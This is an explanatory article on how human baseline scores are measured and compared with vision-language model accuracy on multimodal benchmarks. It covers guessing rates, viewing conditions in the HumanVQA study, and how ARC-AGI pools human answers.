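# Human ceiling and model accuracy on multimodal benchmarks: what the gap shows and how it varies with reasoning difficulty

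## What a human ceiling is and how the gap is calculated

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a street and the question "How many bicycles are there?", it writes a number or picks one from a list. Some papers call these systems "multimodal large language models". Others, such as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), reserve that name for a wider class of systems that may also take video or audio.

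Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark becomes useful once enough researchers adopt it for results from different models to be comparable. Many benchmark papers also report a human score on the same questions. The human–model gap is the difference between that score and a model's score.

### Questions, accuracy and guessing

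The two main formats for benchmark questions are multiple choice, where one option in a short list is correct, and free answer, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The guessing rate is the accuracy expected from picking answers at random, which is 50% with two options, 25% with four, and close to zero for free answers.

Scoring rules can greatly change the guessing rate. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) puts each question to a model several times, shifting the options by one place each time, and gives credit only if the model answers correctly every time. With four options, four independent random guesses are all correct once in 256 attempts on average. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) pairs two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order. For example, one caption describes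 a tree in a shopping cart and the other a shopping cart in a tree. A model rates all four pairings of image and caption. The group score, the strictest of the three scores, gives credit only if both correct pairings rate higher than both wrong ones. Four of the 24 possible orderings meet that condition, so the guessing rate is one in six.

Open-ended answers prevent a model from guessing the right option by luck, but someone or something has to grade them. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) ran Gemini 3.6 Flash on NExT-QA, a benchmark of questions about short videos. It scored 86.7% when it was shown the answer options. Without them, it scored 63.2% or 54.0%, depending on which of two language models graded the answers.

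The guessing rate also understates what a model can score without the image or video. Piercy and colleagues found that models scored well above chance on six video benchmarks when the video was withheld, because the wording of the questions and options gives clues to the answers. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) also reports that text-only models could answer some of the college-level questions in an image benchmark.

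### How human scores entered the field

Visual question answering benchmarks have included human scores from early on. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected ten answers to each question from crowdworkers and counted an open-ended answer as fully correct if at least three workers had given it. People scored 83.30% under this rule, and the best model scored 58.16%. Because the answer key consisted of other people's answers, the human score measured agreement between people. Thrush and colleagues (2022) had at least ten crowdworkers judge each pairing of image and caption. The workers reached a group score of 85.50%, while no model scored above 14.50%, which is below the guessing rate. For *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 college seniors as experts, three for each of 30 subjects, and let them consult textbooks but not the internet. The worst, medium and best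 expert results were 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6%, while OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 56.8%.

That gap has since closed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 stood at 90.64% on 1 September 2026 on the *MMMU Pro* leaderboard (2026) run by the testing firm Vals AI, which has stopped running the test on new models. Vals AI describes 88.6% as the upper bound of reported expert performance and the leading models as slightly above it. The comparison is loose because the models took the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, a revised set of questions, while the students had taken the original set.

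### Baseline, ceiling and answer key

Papers often run together three quantities that can lie far apart.

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on a benchmark under a stated procedure. It becomes a human ceiling when someone treats it as the upper bound for judging models, which is an interpretation that the measurement alone does not justify. Both differ from the highest score that correct answers can earn under the answer key. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a checklist of 46 good practices for benchmark developers, lists the limits of the metric, the human level and the random level as separate items to report.

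Thrush and colleagues described their crowdworker score of 85.50% as a more conservative baseline than the perfect score of the expert annotators who wrote the items. Some of the shortfall came from how the task was presented. For the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them", all ten workers accepted both images, although the experts agreed that one fitted better. Thrush and colleagues suspected that showing both images and both captions together would have raised the human scores substantially. The crowdworker score was therefore a poor estimate of the highest score people could reach.

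A human score depends on how people are tested and how their results are summarized. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people under several procedures and found that the score varied with the procedure. It called the best one "a standardized reference, not a human ceiling" because participants could not zoom in on the image. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local visual cues into a whole figure. People averaged 66.43% on it, but 107 of the 120 items (89%) were each solved by at least one person, so using the average as a ceiling sets it well below what the participants could solve collectively.

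An answer key can hold scores down by being too narrow. Agrawal and colleagues matched open-ended answers to the key word for word, so "happy" and "joyful" counted as different answers. People scored only 21.50% on questions beginning with "why", which understates how well they can explain a picture.

The answer key may also be wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong in the key, a person who answers every question correctly scores 90%, and a model can do better only by matching the key's mistakes. Piercy and colleagues corrected 20.5% of the answers in the key for LVBench, a widely used benchmark of long videos. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) re-annotated the images behind POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not there, and the ranking of the models changed. Text benchmarks have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index,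 cites a review that found between 2% and 42% of questions invalid, depending on the benchmark.

### Three ways to state the gap

In the three measures of the gap below, *h* is human accuracy, *m* is model accuracy and *g* is the guessing rate, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

- Difference in points: *h* − *m*, usually given in percentage points.
- Chance-corrected difference: (*h* − *g*)/(1 − *g*) minus (*m* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), which simplifies to (*h* − *m*)/(1 − *g*).
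- Ratio of error rates: (1 − *m*)/(1 − *h*), the number of errors the model makes for each human error.

Each fraction in the second measure is a chance-corrected accuracy, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. It is negative when a model does worse than guessing, as every model did on Winoground's group score.

Which benchmark has the larger gap can depend on the measure. The table gives each measure for three invented benchmarks. A has two-option questions, while B and C have free-form answers.

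| Benchmark | Guessing rate | Human | Model | Difference in points | Chance-corrected difference | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 80% | 15 | 0.30 | 4 |
| B | 0% | 80% | 60% | 20 | 0.20 | 2 |
| C | 0% | 99% | 93% | 6 | 0.06 | 7 |

Between A and B, the gap is larger on B when measured in points, but larger on A by the other two measures. When C is included, each measure puts the largest gap on a different benchmark. All three measures are correct. On A, random guessing scores 50%, so a 15-point gap covers nearly a third of the range above chance. On C, people fail 1% of the time and the model fails 7% of the time, so the model's error rate is seven times as high. That ratio would matter to someone deciding whether to replace a human checker, even though the gap in points looks trivial.

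Chance correction is needed most when benchmarks differ in the number of answer options. Kang and colleagues drew items from benchmarks with two to five options, where guessing rates range from 50% to 20%, and cut every item to two options so that they could pool the results. They then restored the original options on 192 items. Among people who read the question first and had unlimited time to view the image, accuracy was 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the full list. After correction for chance, assuming a 25% guessing rate for the full list, the scores are 0.47 and 0.44, so nearly all of the drop comes from the lower chance of guessing correctly.

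The correction assumes that anyone who does not know the answer picks evenly among the options. But a person who can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and a model may do much better than chance using only the text. In the MMMU results, random choice gives 22.1%, but GPT-4 scored 34.9% without any image. The corrected gap between the best experts and GPT-4V is 0.41 with 22.1% as the floor and 0.49 with 34.9%.

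Chance correction doesn't change the ratio of error rates, because the factor 1 − *g* cancels. But when the human score is close to 100%, a few wrong answer keys can greatly distort the ratio. If one key in 200 on benchmark C is wrong and both the people and the model lose the point, removing those items lowers human errors from 1% to 0.5% and model errors from 7% to 6.5%. The ratio then rises from 7 to 13, while the difference stays at about 6 points.

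*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) introduces EscherVerse, a benchmark of 8,000 questions. Eleven people each answered all of them and averaged 90.62%, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57.26%. The gap is 33.36 percentage points, and the model made between four and five errors for each human error. From here on, "human–model gap" means the difference in percentage points, and the other two measures keep their own names.

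### Perception, integration and reasoning

Researchers sort questions into tiers by what a solver has to do, because an overall gap alone can't be traced to a particular kind of question.

A photograph shows a railway platform where a wall clock reads ten past nine. A departure board lists a train to Leeds at 9:05 and one to York at 9:20. A woman with a suitcase stands beside an empty track with her hands over her face.

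"What time does the clock show?" belongs to the perception tier because the solver reads the answer off the image. "Which of the listed trains has yet to leave?" belongs to the integration tier because the solver needs both the clock and the board. "Why is the woman upset?" belongs to the reasoning tier. She has probably missed the train to Leeds, but the solver has to infer this from the time, the board, the empty track and knowledge of how people feel about missed trains. The tiers do not always match the order of difficulty. Stanford HAI reports that the top model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was right 50.6% of the time, against 90.1% for people, even though reading a clock seems the easiest of the three tasks.

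There is no standard scheme for classifying questions. Liu and colleagues divide them into perception, which they define as gathering information from sensory inputs, and reasoning, which is drawing conclusions from that information. They have no tier in between, so the question about the trains would have to go into one or the other. Yue and colleagues say that MMMU measures perception, knowledge and reasoning. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj use four levels: perception, alignment, reasoning and embodiment, the last of which covers planning and acting in an environment. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers how old a person would need to be to answer each question, and on that basis they put their best model at the level of a 4.74-year-old child. "Reasoning" scores from different papers may therefore cover different kinds of question, and the shared label alone does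 not make them comparable.

"Integration" is especially confusing because it has two senses. In the first, the solver combines several visual elements, as with the clock and the board, or the local cues in *GestaltBench*. In the second, the solver combines an image with a text. If the board were missing from the photograph and the question supplied a typed timetable instead, the answer would still be York, but the solver would have to combine the photograph with the timetable to reach it. Winoground tests integration in this second sense. A model might succeed at one and fail at the other, so each result on the integration tier needs a note saying which sense it concerns.

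### Two meanings of alignment

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that an AI system acts according to human intentions or values. Researchers who study multimodal models use the word for a relation between types of input, as when Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj apply it to the skill of matching words to the right parts of an image.

Multimodal alignment here means how closely a model's representation and use of content in an image match its representation and use of the same content in text. Unlike the first meaning of alignment, it does not involve human values. A simple test is to show the model the departure board once as a photograph and once as typed text, and ask each time which train has yet to leave. A model that answers "York" to the text and "Leeds" to the photograph treats the same content differently depending on its format. A model that answers "Leeds" both times is wrong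 but consistent, and its accuracy would not show that consistency.

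## How viewing conditions change the human score

What people can report about an image depends on how long they see it and whether the question comes before or after it. People can tell a kitchen from a street after a very short look, but finding a small object takes longer and is easier if they know which object to look for. Papers that introduce benchmarks seldom describe either of these viewing conditions, so readers usually can't tell how participants viewed the images when a published human score was measured.

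HumanVQA, a November 2026 study by Kang and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology, measured how much viewing conditions change the human score. The team audited existing benchmark papers, then tested people on the same questions under four viewing conditions.

### Human baselines in 101 benchmark papers

The audit covered the 101 benchmarks that VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing VLMs, included in January 2026. A language model located the relevant passages in each paper, and a team member checked every entry.

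Of the 101 papers, 52 contain no human baseline. Another 28 give a human score but not the number of participants. Only the paper on MMLongBench-Doc, a long-document benchmark, gives a time limit. Kang and colleagues list only *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) as giving a screen resolution. That entry is doubtful because the resolution in question, 2246 × 1582 pixels, is the average size of the benchmark's images.

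Of the 47 papers that give a human score, 40 report one above 70%. Kang and colleagues stress that they found a gap in documentation, and that the original tests may have been careful. But without the missing details, nobody can repeat those tests or judge whether people and models had comparable access to the images.

### The four conditions

Kang and colleagues drew 96 items at random from each of ten benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, 960 in all. The items cover fine detail in large photographs (V\*, MME-RealWorld), the positions of objects (WhatsUp), negation (NegBench) and word order (Winoground), among other things. The team reduced every item to two answer options.

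In two conditions the image appeared for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for the eyes to move. In the other two it stayed until the participant pressed a key. Participants saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it. A patch of visual noise followed every image for 100 or 200 milliseconds, to stop them from getting details from a lingering impression of the image. They then chose an answer.

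One hundred people took the test online. They matched a box on the screen to a credit card so that the software could show images 2.5, 4.2 or 6.7 inches wide on any monitor, and they sat 22 inches away, as instructed. Another 20 took the test in a laboratory with a chin rest, and a further 33 answered a subset of items with the original answer options. The 153 participants completed 35,136 trials. Nobody in the main study saw the same item twice, so each item was answered by different people under different conditions.

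The table gives the online results. The last column shows how many of the 20 models scored higher than people. Kang and colleagues give this count for the glimpse and for guided search, and the other two counts follow from the accuracies they list.

| Condition | Time with image | Question first appears | Human accuracy | Chance-corrected | Models ahead of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After image | 66.9% | 0.34 | 13 |
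| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before image | 68.7% | 0.37 | 13 |
| Free viewing | Self-paced | After image | 75.8% | 0.52 | 7 |
| Guided search | Self-paced | Before image | 81.0% | 0.62 | 6 |

Viewing time affected the score more than question order did. Compared with an 80-millisecond glimpse, self-paced viewing added 8.8 points when the question came after the image and 12.2 points when it came first. Reading the question first added 5.2 points with self-paced viewing but only 1.8 points with a glimpse, which is close to the smallest effect the study could detect. This makes sense if knowing the question helps people search the image, since a glimpse leaves no time to search.

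The difference between the worst and best conditions was 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.5 to 15.6. Because guessing gives 50%, those 14 points are 28% of the range between guessing and a perfect score. Across benchmarks, the difference ranged from 6.7 points on SugarCrepe, which tests how well a caption fits an image, to 24.4 points on RealWorldQA. On one Winoground item, all five people were right under guided search, but only one of six was right after a glimpse.

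Other details of the display mattered less. Accuracy rose by only 2.7 points between the smallest and largest image sizes, and the length of the noise patch had no measurable effect.

Median viewing times in the self-paced conditions were only 1.8 to 2.7 seconds. People do better on some visual tasks when they look for much longer. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) tested how well people could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Their accuracy on the AI-generated images reached 80% with 10 seconds of viewing and 82% with 20 seconds, while their accuracy on real photographs levelled off by 5 seconds. These figures don't apply directly to question answering, which is a different task, but they make it plausible that HumanVQA's participants would have scored higher if they had looked for longer.

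### What this does to comparisons with models

On the same questions, seven of the 20 models scored higher than people who had a glimpse and lower than people who did a guided search. One of them, GPT-4o mini, scored 72.4%, which is 5.5 points above the human score after a glimpse and 8.6 points below the human score after a guided search.

The 20 models include six dual encoders, such as CLIP. These turn the image and each answer option into separate lists of numbers and pick the option whose list best matches the image's. They do not write answers, so they fall outside the definition of a VLM used here. All six scored below people in every condition. Without them, 13 of 14 models beat the glimpse score and 6 of 14 beat the guided-search score.

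Most of the remaining 14 models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, such as LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters and InternVL2.5 with 1 billion. Only two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, came out in 2026, and they scored 93.5% and 88.4%, above people in all four conditions. For such models, the viewing condition changes only the size of the lead. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads by 26.6 points when people get a glimpse and by 12.5 points when they do a guided search. The number of models ahead of people changes from 13 to 6 partly because many of the models chosen happened to score between 67% and 81%. A test of only the newest models might have found no change in that number.

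Models also have something like viewing conditions, because developers choose how much image detail they receive. Kang and colleagues varied this for Qwen2.5-7B by limiting the number of visual tokens, the units into which the model divides an image. Its accuracy was 87.5% with up to 1,280 tokens, 80.9% with 64 and 76.1% with 16. With 64 tokens it was about as accurate as people under guided search, and with 1,280 it was much more accurate. A fair comparison therefore has to report both the viewing conditions for people and the token limit for the model.

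Asking a model to imitate a hurried viewer doesn't replace testing people. Kang and colleagues prompted 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each of the four conditions, for example after seeing the image for 80 milliseconds. The accuracy of a model's predictions varied by at most 3 points across the conditions, while people's accuracy varied by 14 points.

### Answer format

The two-option format made many questions easier than the ones models usually face. To test whether this explained the results, the study had the 33 additional participants answer 192 items with their original options, which averaged four per item. MME-RealWorld, RealWorldQA, V\* and WhatsUp each supplied 48 of the items. The corrected columns again use an assumed guessing rate of 25% for the original options.

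| Condition | Two options | Original options | Two options, corrected | Original options, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 59.2% | 41.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Cued glimpse | 62.3% | 41.5% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Free viewing | 67.2% | 51.0% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Guided search | 73.6% | 57.8% | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Restoring the original answer options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points, more than the largest overall effect of viewing condition. In all four conditions, accuracy fell mostly because people were less likely to guess correctly. Guided search kept its advantage in both formats. With the full list of answers, people did 16.7 points better than after a glimpse, and with only two answers to choose from, they did 14.4 points better.

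Kang and colleagues compared five differences between viewing conditions across formats. Only the advantage of guided search over a cued glimpse changed reliably, growing from 11.3 to 16.3 points. This growth looks like an effect of the guessing rate, since the differences corrected for guessing are 0.23 and 0.22.

The number of answer options can still change whether a model scores above or below people, because some models lose more accuracy than people do when the original options are restored, and others lose less. With two options, Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.7% on these items, 8.1 points above people under guided search. With the original options it scored 51.3%, 6.5 points below them. GPT-6 Luna fell only from 89.7% to 80.3%, so its lead over people grew. A human score collected with two options is therefore a poor baseline for a model tested with four, even after the usual correction.

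### V\*: 98.95% or 60.6%

Three of the ten benchmarks already had a single published human score. Kang and colleagues set those scores beside their own.

| Benchmark | Published | Glimpse | Cued glimpse | Free viewing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 98.95% | 48.0% | 47.8% | 51.7% | 60.6% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 65.1% | 67.4% | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| Winoground | 89.5% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 81.7% | 87.5% |

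Reported human scores differ most on V\*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in large, crowded photographs. Of these, 115 are about an attribute of an object, such as the colour of a clock, and 76 are about the relative position of two objects, such as whether a broom is left or right of a folded chair. Wu and Xie give a human score of 98.95% without describing who took the test or how. In HumanVQA, people scored near chance in three of the four conditions and reached only 60.6% under guided search.

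The raw 38-point difference understates the disagreement because guessing gives 36% on the original questions but 50% on the two-option versions. Corrected for chance, the scores are 0.98 and 0.21.

Kang and colleagues caution that the comparison is approximate, because they used 96 of the items and a different format. Neither difference can explain much of the gap between the scores. The published score corresponds to 189 correct answers out of 191, so even if the sample had included both missed questions, the same answers would have earned 94 out of 96, or 97.9%. Cutting the options to two should have raised the score.

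An object 50 pixels wide in a photograph 2,246 pixels wide is about 4 millimetres wide when the photograph fills 6.7 inches of screen. When the photograph fills 2.5 inches, the object is about 1.4 millimetres wide, and the participant has to find it and identify its colour or material from 22 inches away. HumanVQA's participants could not enlarge the image. Wu and Xie do not say whether theirs could, but they compare the search their benchmark requires to the way people zoom in on their phones.

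Kang and colleagues suggest that many targets were too small to make out at any of the sizes they used, which would also explain why larger images helped so little. But some targets must have been visible, since knowing the question in advance raised self-paced accuracy on V\* from 51.7% to 60.6%. Short viewing times may account for part of the remaining shortfall, because two or three seconds is not long to search a crowded photograph. Separating the two explanations would require a test in which people can zoom and have a reason to take their time. Kang and colleagues list a zoom condition as future work.

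Enlarging small details can greatly improve model accuracy. *ZoomGain* (2026) introduces a benchmark of fine details, such as the logo on a piece of hockey equipment. Four models scored 43.7 to 48.1 points higher when given an enlarged crop of the relevant region along with the full image. These results are for models, but a person who cannot make out a logo faces a similar problem.

Researchers now routinely let models zoom on V\*. In *Learning Where to Look* (2026), models can call a zoom tool several times before answering. One version of the model in *ZoomLynx* (2026), with about 4 billion parameters and training in how to zoom, scored 94.76%. That is 4 points below the published human score and 34 points above the human score for guided search in HumanVQA. The HumanVQA comparison would be unfair to people because they had no zoom, and the two tests also used different answer formats.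 The comparison with the published score may be fairer, but nobody can confirm that without knowing how Wu and Xie's participants viewed the images.

Kang and colleagues think the published scores were meant only to show that people could solve the tasks, so they do not treat the mismatch as a fault in the earlier work. A score near 100% is good evidence that people can, since it shows that the answers are in the images and that the key is mostly right. But Wu and Xie also use near-perfect human scores as a target, arguing that models have considerable room to improve. For that purpose, it matters how people saw the images.

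### MMVP and Winoground

MMVP has 300 questions about 150 pairs of images. The two images in each pair look clearly different to a person, but CLIP, which many VLMs used to process images, encodes them almost identically. A typical question is whether a dog faces left or right. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which introduced MMVP, reports that four volunteers averaged 95.7% and presents this as evidence that the questions are easy. HumanVQA's participants scored 82.5% under guided search, 13 points lower. Small targets are a less likely reason for the gap here than on V\*, and *Eyes Wide Shut?* gives too little detail about its volunteers to determine the cause.

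Sources also differ on what the published human score measures. Models get credit on MMVP only for answering both questions in a pair correctly, and Kang and colleagues describe the human score in the same way, but *Eyes Wide Shut?* gives it as a share of questions. If people missed 4.3% of the questions, they got both right in somewhere between 91.4% and 95.7% of the pairs, depending on whether the misses fell in different pairs or the same ones. GPT-4V got 38.7% of pairs right in that paper, so the gap was between 53 and 57 points. The uncertainty hardly mattered in early 2024, but it would leave unclear whether a model that scored 93% had done better than people.

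HumanVQA's participants scored 87.5% on Winoground, two points below the published human score of 89.5%, but the two scores are not directly comparable. HumanVQA's participants chose between two captions for one image, so they had a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The published figure is a text score, which requires the right caption for both images in a set, so the chance is 25%. A person who is right on 87.5% of single choices gets both right in between 75% and 87.5% of sets. Measured the same way, the published score is therefore between 2 and 14.5 points higher than HumanVQA's. Thrush and colleagues also pooled their workers' votes for each pairing, which tends to remove individual mistakes.

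### How far the results reach

The averages for each condition are fairly reliable. Resampling the participants or the items gives nearly the same confidence intervals, about 1.5 points either way. People scored highest with guided search on every benchmark, at every image size, and both online and in the laboratory. Online exposure times were also close to the intended 80 milliseconds, with a median of 83.9.

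Results for single items are much less certain. Each item had between four and nine online answers per condition, with a median of six, so one person's mistake can move an item's score by 17 points. The Winoground item that went from one correct answer in six to five in five illustrates how large an effect can be, but a single item is little evidence of how often such effects occur.

The two conditions in which the question came last also tested memory. Participants had to remember the image until they read the question, and they may have forgotten a relevant detail they had seen. The 5.2-point advantage of reading the question first therefore can't all be attributed to better searching.

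The participants were adults fluent in English, and the online group lived in the United States. Every question was multiple choice. The effect of viewing conditions on open-ended answers, or on questions that require specialist knowledge, remains untested. On a college-level physics diagram, for instance, a few more seconds with the image might help less than access to a textbook.

### The recommended protocol

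Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard way to collect a human baseline. It is closest to how models are tested, since most VLMs receive the question with the image and can use the question to decide what to look for. It also gave the most consistent answers, with participants agreeing unanimously on 44.8% of items, compared with 21.6% after a glimpse. They suggest reserving the brief conditions for diagnosing what kind of looking a question requires.

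HumanVQA also recommends using the same items, answer options and scoring for people and models. When a benchmark depends on small details, people should be able to zoom or see the image at full resolution. If they can't, researchers should label the human score "display-limited". By that standard, HumanVQA's own human score of 60.6% on V\* should have this label.

A paper that reports a human score should also report the viewing time, the order of question and image, the image size and resolution, the viewing distance, the answer format, the number of people who answered each item, and how well they agreed. Most of this would fit in a short paragraph, and none of it requires a laboratory. The online version of HumanVQA, for example, controlled image size by using a credit card as a reference and recorded viewing times in the browser.

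Kang and colleagues do not call even their best score a ceiling, because participants could not zoom. Participants also usually moved on within a few seconds. Each of the 20 models correctly answered at least 32 items that the majority of guided-search participants got wrong, which would be hard to explain if the majority's performance were the best the images allow. On V\*, the published score suggests that people can do far better than 60.6% under other conditions, but too few details are available to tell what those conditions were.

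## Who is tested and how their answers are combined

Even when everyone sees the images under the same conditions, researchers have to choose whom to test and how to combine the answers into one score. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, the human score is 60% under one rule for combining answers and 100% under another. That 40-point difference is much larger than the 14 points between HumanVQA's worst and best viewing conditions.

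### One set of answers, six scores

Suppose five people answer the same ten two-option questions and get 9, 7, 6, 6 and 4 right. All five are right on one question, four are right on each of three questions, three on each of four questions, two on one question, and one on the last question.

| Pooling rule | What counts | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | Mean of the five scores | 64% |
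| Median person | Middle score | 60% |
| Best person | Highest score | 90% |
| Majority vote | Questions that at least three people got right | 80% |
| Panel of two | Questions that at least two people got right | 90% |
| Panel of one | Questions that at least one person got right | 100% |

A model that scored 75% would be ahead of the average and median person and behind people by the other four rules.

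The highest individual score is partly luck when each person answers few questions. If 20 people each answer 25 questions, with an 80% chance of getting each one right, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them scores 92% or more.

Majority voting raises accuracy when people make different mistakes. If three people each have an independent 80% chance of being right, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. On questions that mislead most people, voting lowers accuracy. If each person has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. *OmniSpatial* (2025), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, gave each question to three of six graduate students, took the majority answer, and presented the resulting accuracy of about 89% as an upper bound. The students agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so voting probably added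 little.

Benchmarks sometimes combine people's answers differently from one task to another. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The human score of 80% on a task about word meanings is an average of individual scores, while the 93.6% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another comes from votes among five people.

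### ARC-AGI-2: 100% or 60%

In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs, then applies it to a new grid. People see coloured cells while models receive arrays of numbers, so it is not strictly a test of VLMs. It is useful here because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested hundreds of people and published scores under several rules for combining their answers.

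At launch, ARC Prize (2025) listed scores of 100% for a panel of "at least 2 humans" and 60% for the panel's average. A model that scored 80% would be 20 points below the panel's score and 20 points above its average.

In *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), 407 participants worked alone in 90-minute sessions and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 per task solved. A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test grid, and these could pass even if no participant solved all of them.

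The panel score is 100% because ARC Prize removed the tasks that failed the two-person test. It would be 100% however hard the average person found the remaining tasks.

Even without selection, a panel can score far above its members. If each of ten people independently has a 60% chance of solving a task, there is a 0.01% chance that nobody solves it and a 0.16% chance that exactly one person does, so at least two succeed 99.8% of the time. The chance of at least two successes falls to 91.3% with five people and 36% with two, so a panel score is hard to interpret without the panel's size. In ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each task.

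This calculation treats all tasks as equally hard. If people solved half the tasks 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time, the average would still be 60%, but a panel of ten would pass only 88% of the tasks.

The average also depends on what is counted. Across all candidate tasks, people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted. For the tasks that passed selection, Chollet and colleagues report 66% when they count test grids and 75% when they group results by task. They put tasks that most people solved easily into the public training set, which may explain why these figures are higher than the 60% ARC Prize reports for the semi-private set, which it uses to rank models.

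Some tasks may pass the two-person rule by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task, a group of ten will include at least two such people 26% of the time, so about a quarter of tasks this hard would enter the benchmark. Most of them would fail with a new group. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a post about the technical report, describes a collection of very hard tasks left over after selection, so the candidate pool did contain such tasks. A task may also have several defensible answers, in which case people would need luck to pick the one in the key. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks are ambiguous and gives this as a reason for allowing two attempts.

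ARC Prize says it adopted the rule to ensure that people could solve each task. The rule serves that purpose well, since two people independently reaching the keyed answer is good evidence that the task is solvable and the key is right. ARC Prize also describes the rule as matching the conditions for AI, which gets two attempts per task. But only the number of attempts matches, because a model is a single solver, while the panel passes a task if any two of up to ten people solve it. The average participant attempted about 33 of the 1,848 test grids in the pool, so the 100% is not any one person's score.

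The launch table also gives a panel score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1, the previous version. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people took that version's private test, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. The 98% therefore appears to be the higher individual score. Comparing it with ARC-AGI-2's panel score of 100% makes ARC-AGI-2 look slightly easier for people, although Chollet and colleagues designed it to be harder.

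### ARC-AGI-3: from second-best to median player

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal and the controls as they play. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), again describes people as able to solve 100% of the benchmark, because ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people had completed.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. These results add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts (42%). All ten players completed one game, but only 2 of 12 completed another. If one person in six can complete the harder game, a new group of ten would include at least two such people only about half the time, so the result depends partly on who happens to be tested. Random play is unlikely to explain the successes, since ARC Prize rejected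 levels that it could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

ARC Prize excluded some sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort. Excluding them makes sense when the aim is to learn what people can do, but it probably raises the completion rate.

When a model finishes a level, its score is the human number of actions divided by the model's number, squared, up to a cap. ARC Prize originally took the human number from the second-best player on each level and later switched to the median player. Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 80 actions, and a model takes 50. The model scores (25/50)², or 25%, against the second-best player and (40/50)², or 64%, against the median player.

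ARC Prize made the change because a lucky early choice could determine who finished in the fewest actions. In at least one level, players could not know the shortest path at the start, and a wrong first move made it impossible to take. Overall scores changed much less than in this example. Together with a higher cap on the score for each level, the change added about half a point for both people and AI.

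ARC Prize's new reference is the median among people who completed the level. It excludes those who got stuck, so it still does not represent the median person.

Papers that combine benchmarks may inherit several definitions of "human level". *VISTA* (2026), which tests models on interactive visual tasks, uses three different ones. It describes a human median for ARC-AGI-3, sets the median score of 106 online workers to 100 for the AI GameStore game collection, and uses the accuracy of 16 adults with degrees for a third benchmark.

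### Which people take the test

Who takes the test matters most when a benchmark requires specialist knowledge, as MMMU does. Even among the college seniors who served as its experts, the best result was 12.4 points above the worst.

Song, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPuzzles*, tried to remove the need for specialist knowledge. They gave logic and spatial puzzles to 70 college-level volunteers and reported percentiles instead of one score. The volunteers' scores varied widely. The table shows them with results from MMMU and the video benchmark EscherVerse.

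| Benchmark | People tested | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 90 college seniors | 76.2% (worst) | 82.6% (medium) | 88.6% (best) |
| VisualPuzzles | 70 college-level volunteers | 57.5% (5th percentile) | 75.0% (median) | 89.3% (95th percentile) |
| EscherVerse | 11 trained annotators | 84.81% (lowest) | 90.62% (mean) | 95.14% (highest) |

Percentiles of human scores show which people a model outscores. The best model that Song and colleagues tested scored 57.0%, half a point below the 5th percentile, 18 points below the median and 32 points below the 95th percentile.

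But part of the spread may be due to chance. Each volunteer answered only a random subset of the 1,168 puzzles, and the 5th percentile score on inductive reasoning was 0%, although guessing would average 25%. Some people probably answered only a few inductive puzzles and missed them all. A percentile band based on such short tests exaggerates the differences in people's ability.

Crowdworkers may score lower when their pay doesn't encourage effort. Declerck and colleagues found that hourly pay for SuperGLUE's human baselines ranged from $3.60 to $23.75, and suspected that low pay had reduced some scores. Crowdworkers may also misread a task that its designers find obvious, as happened on Winoground.

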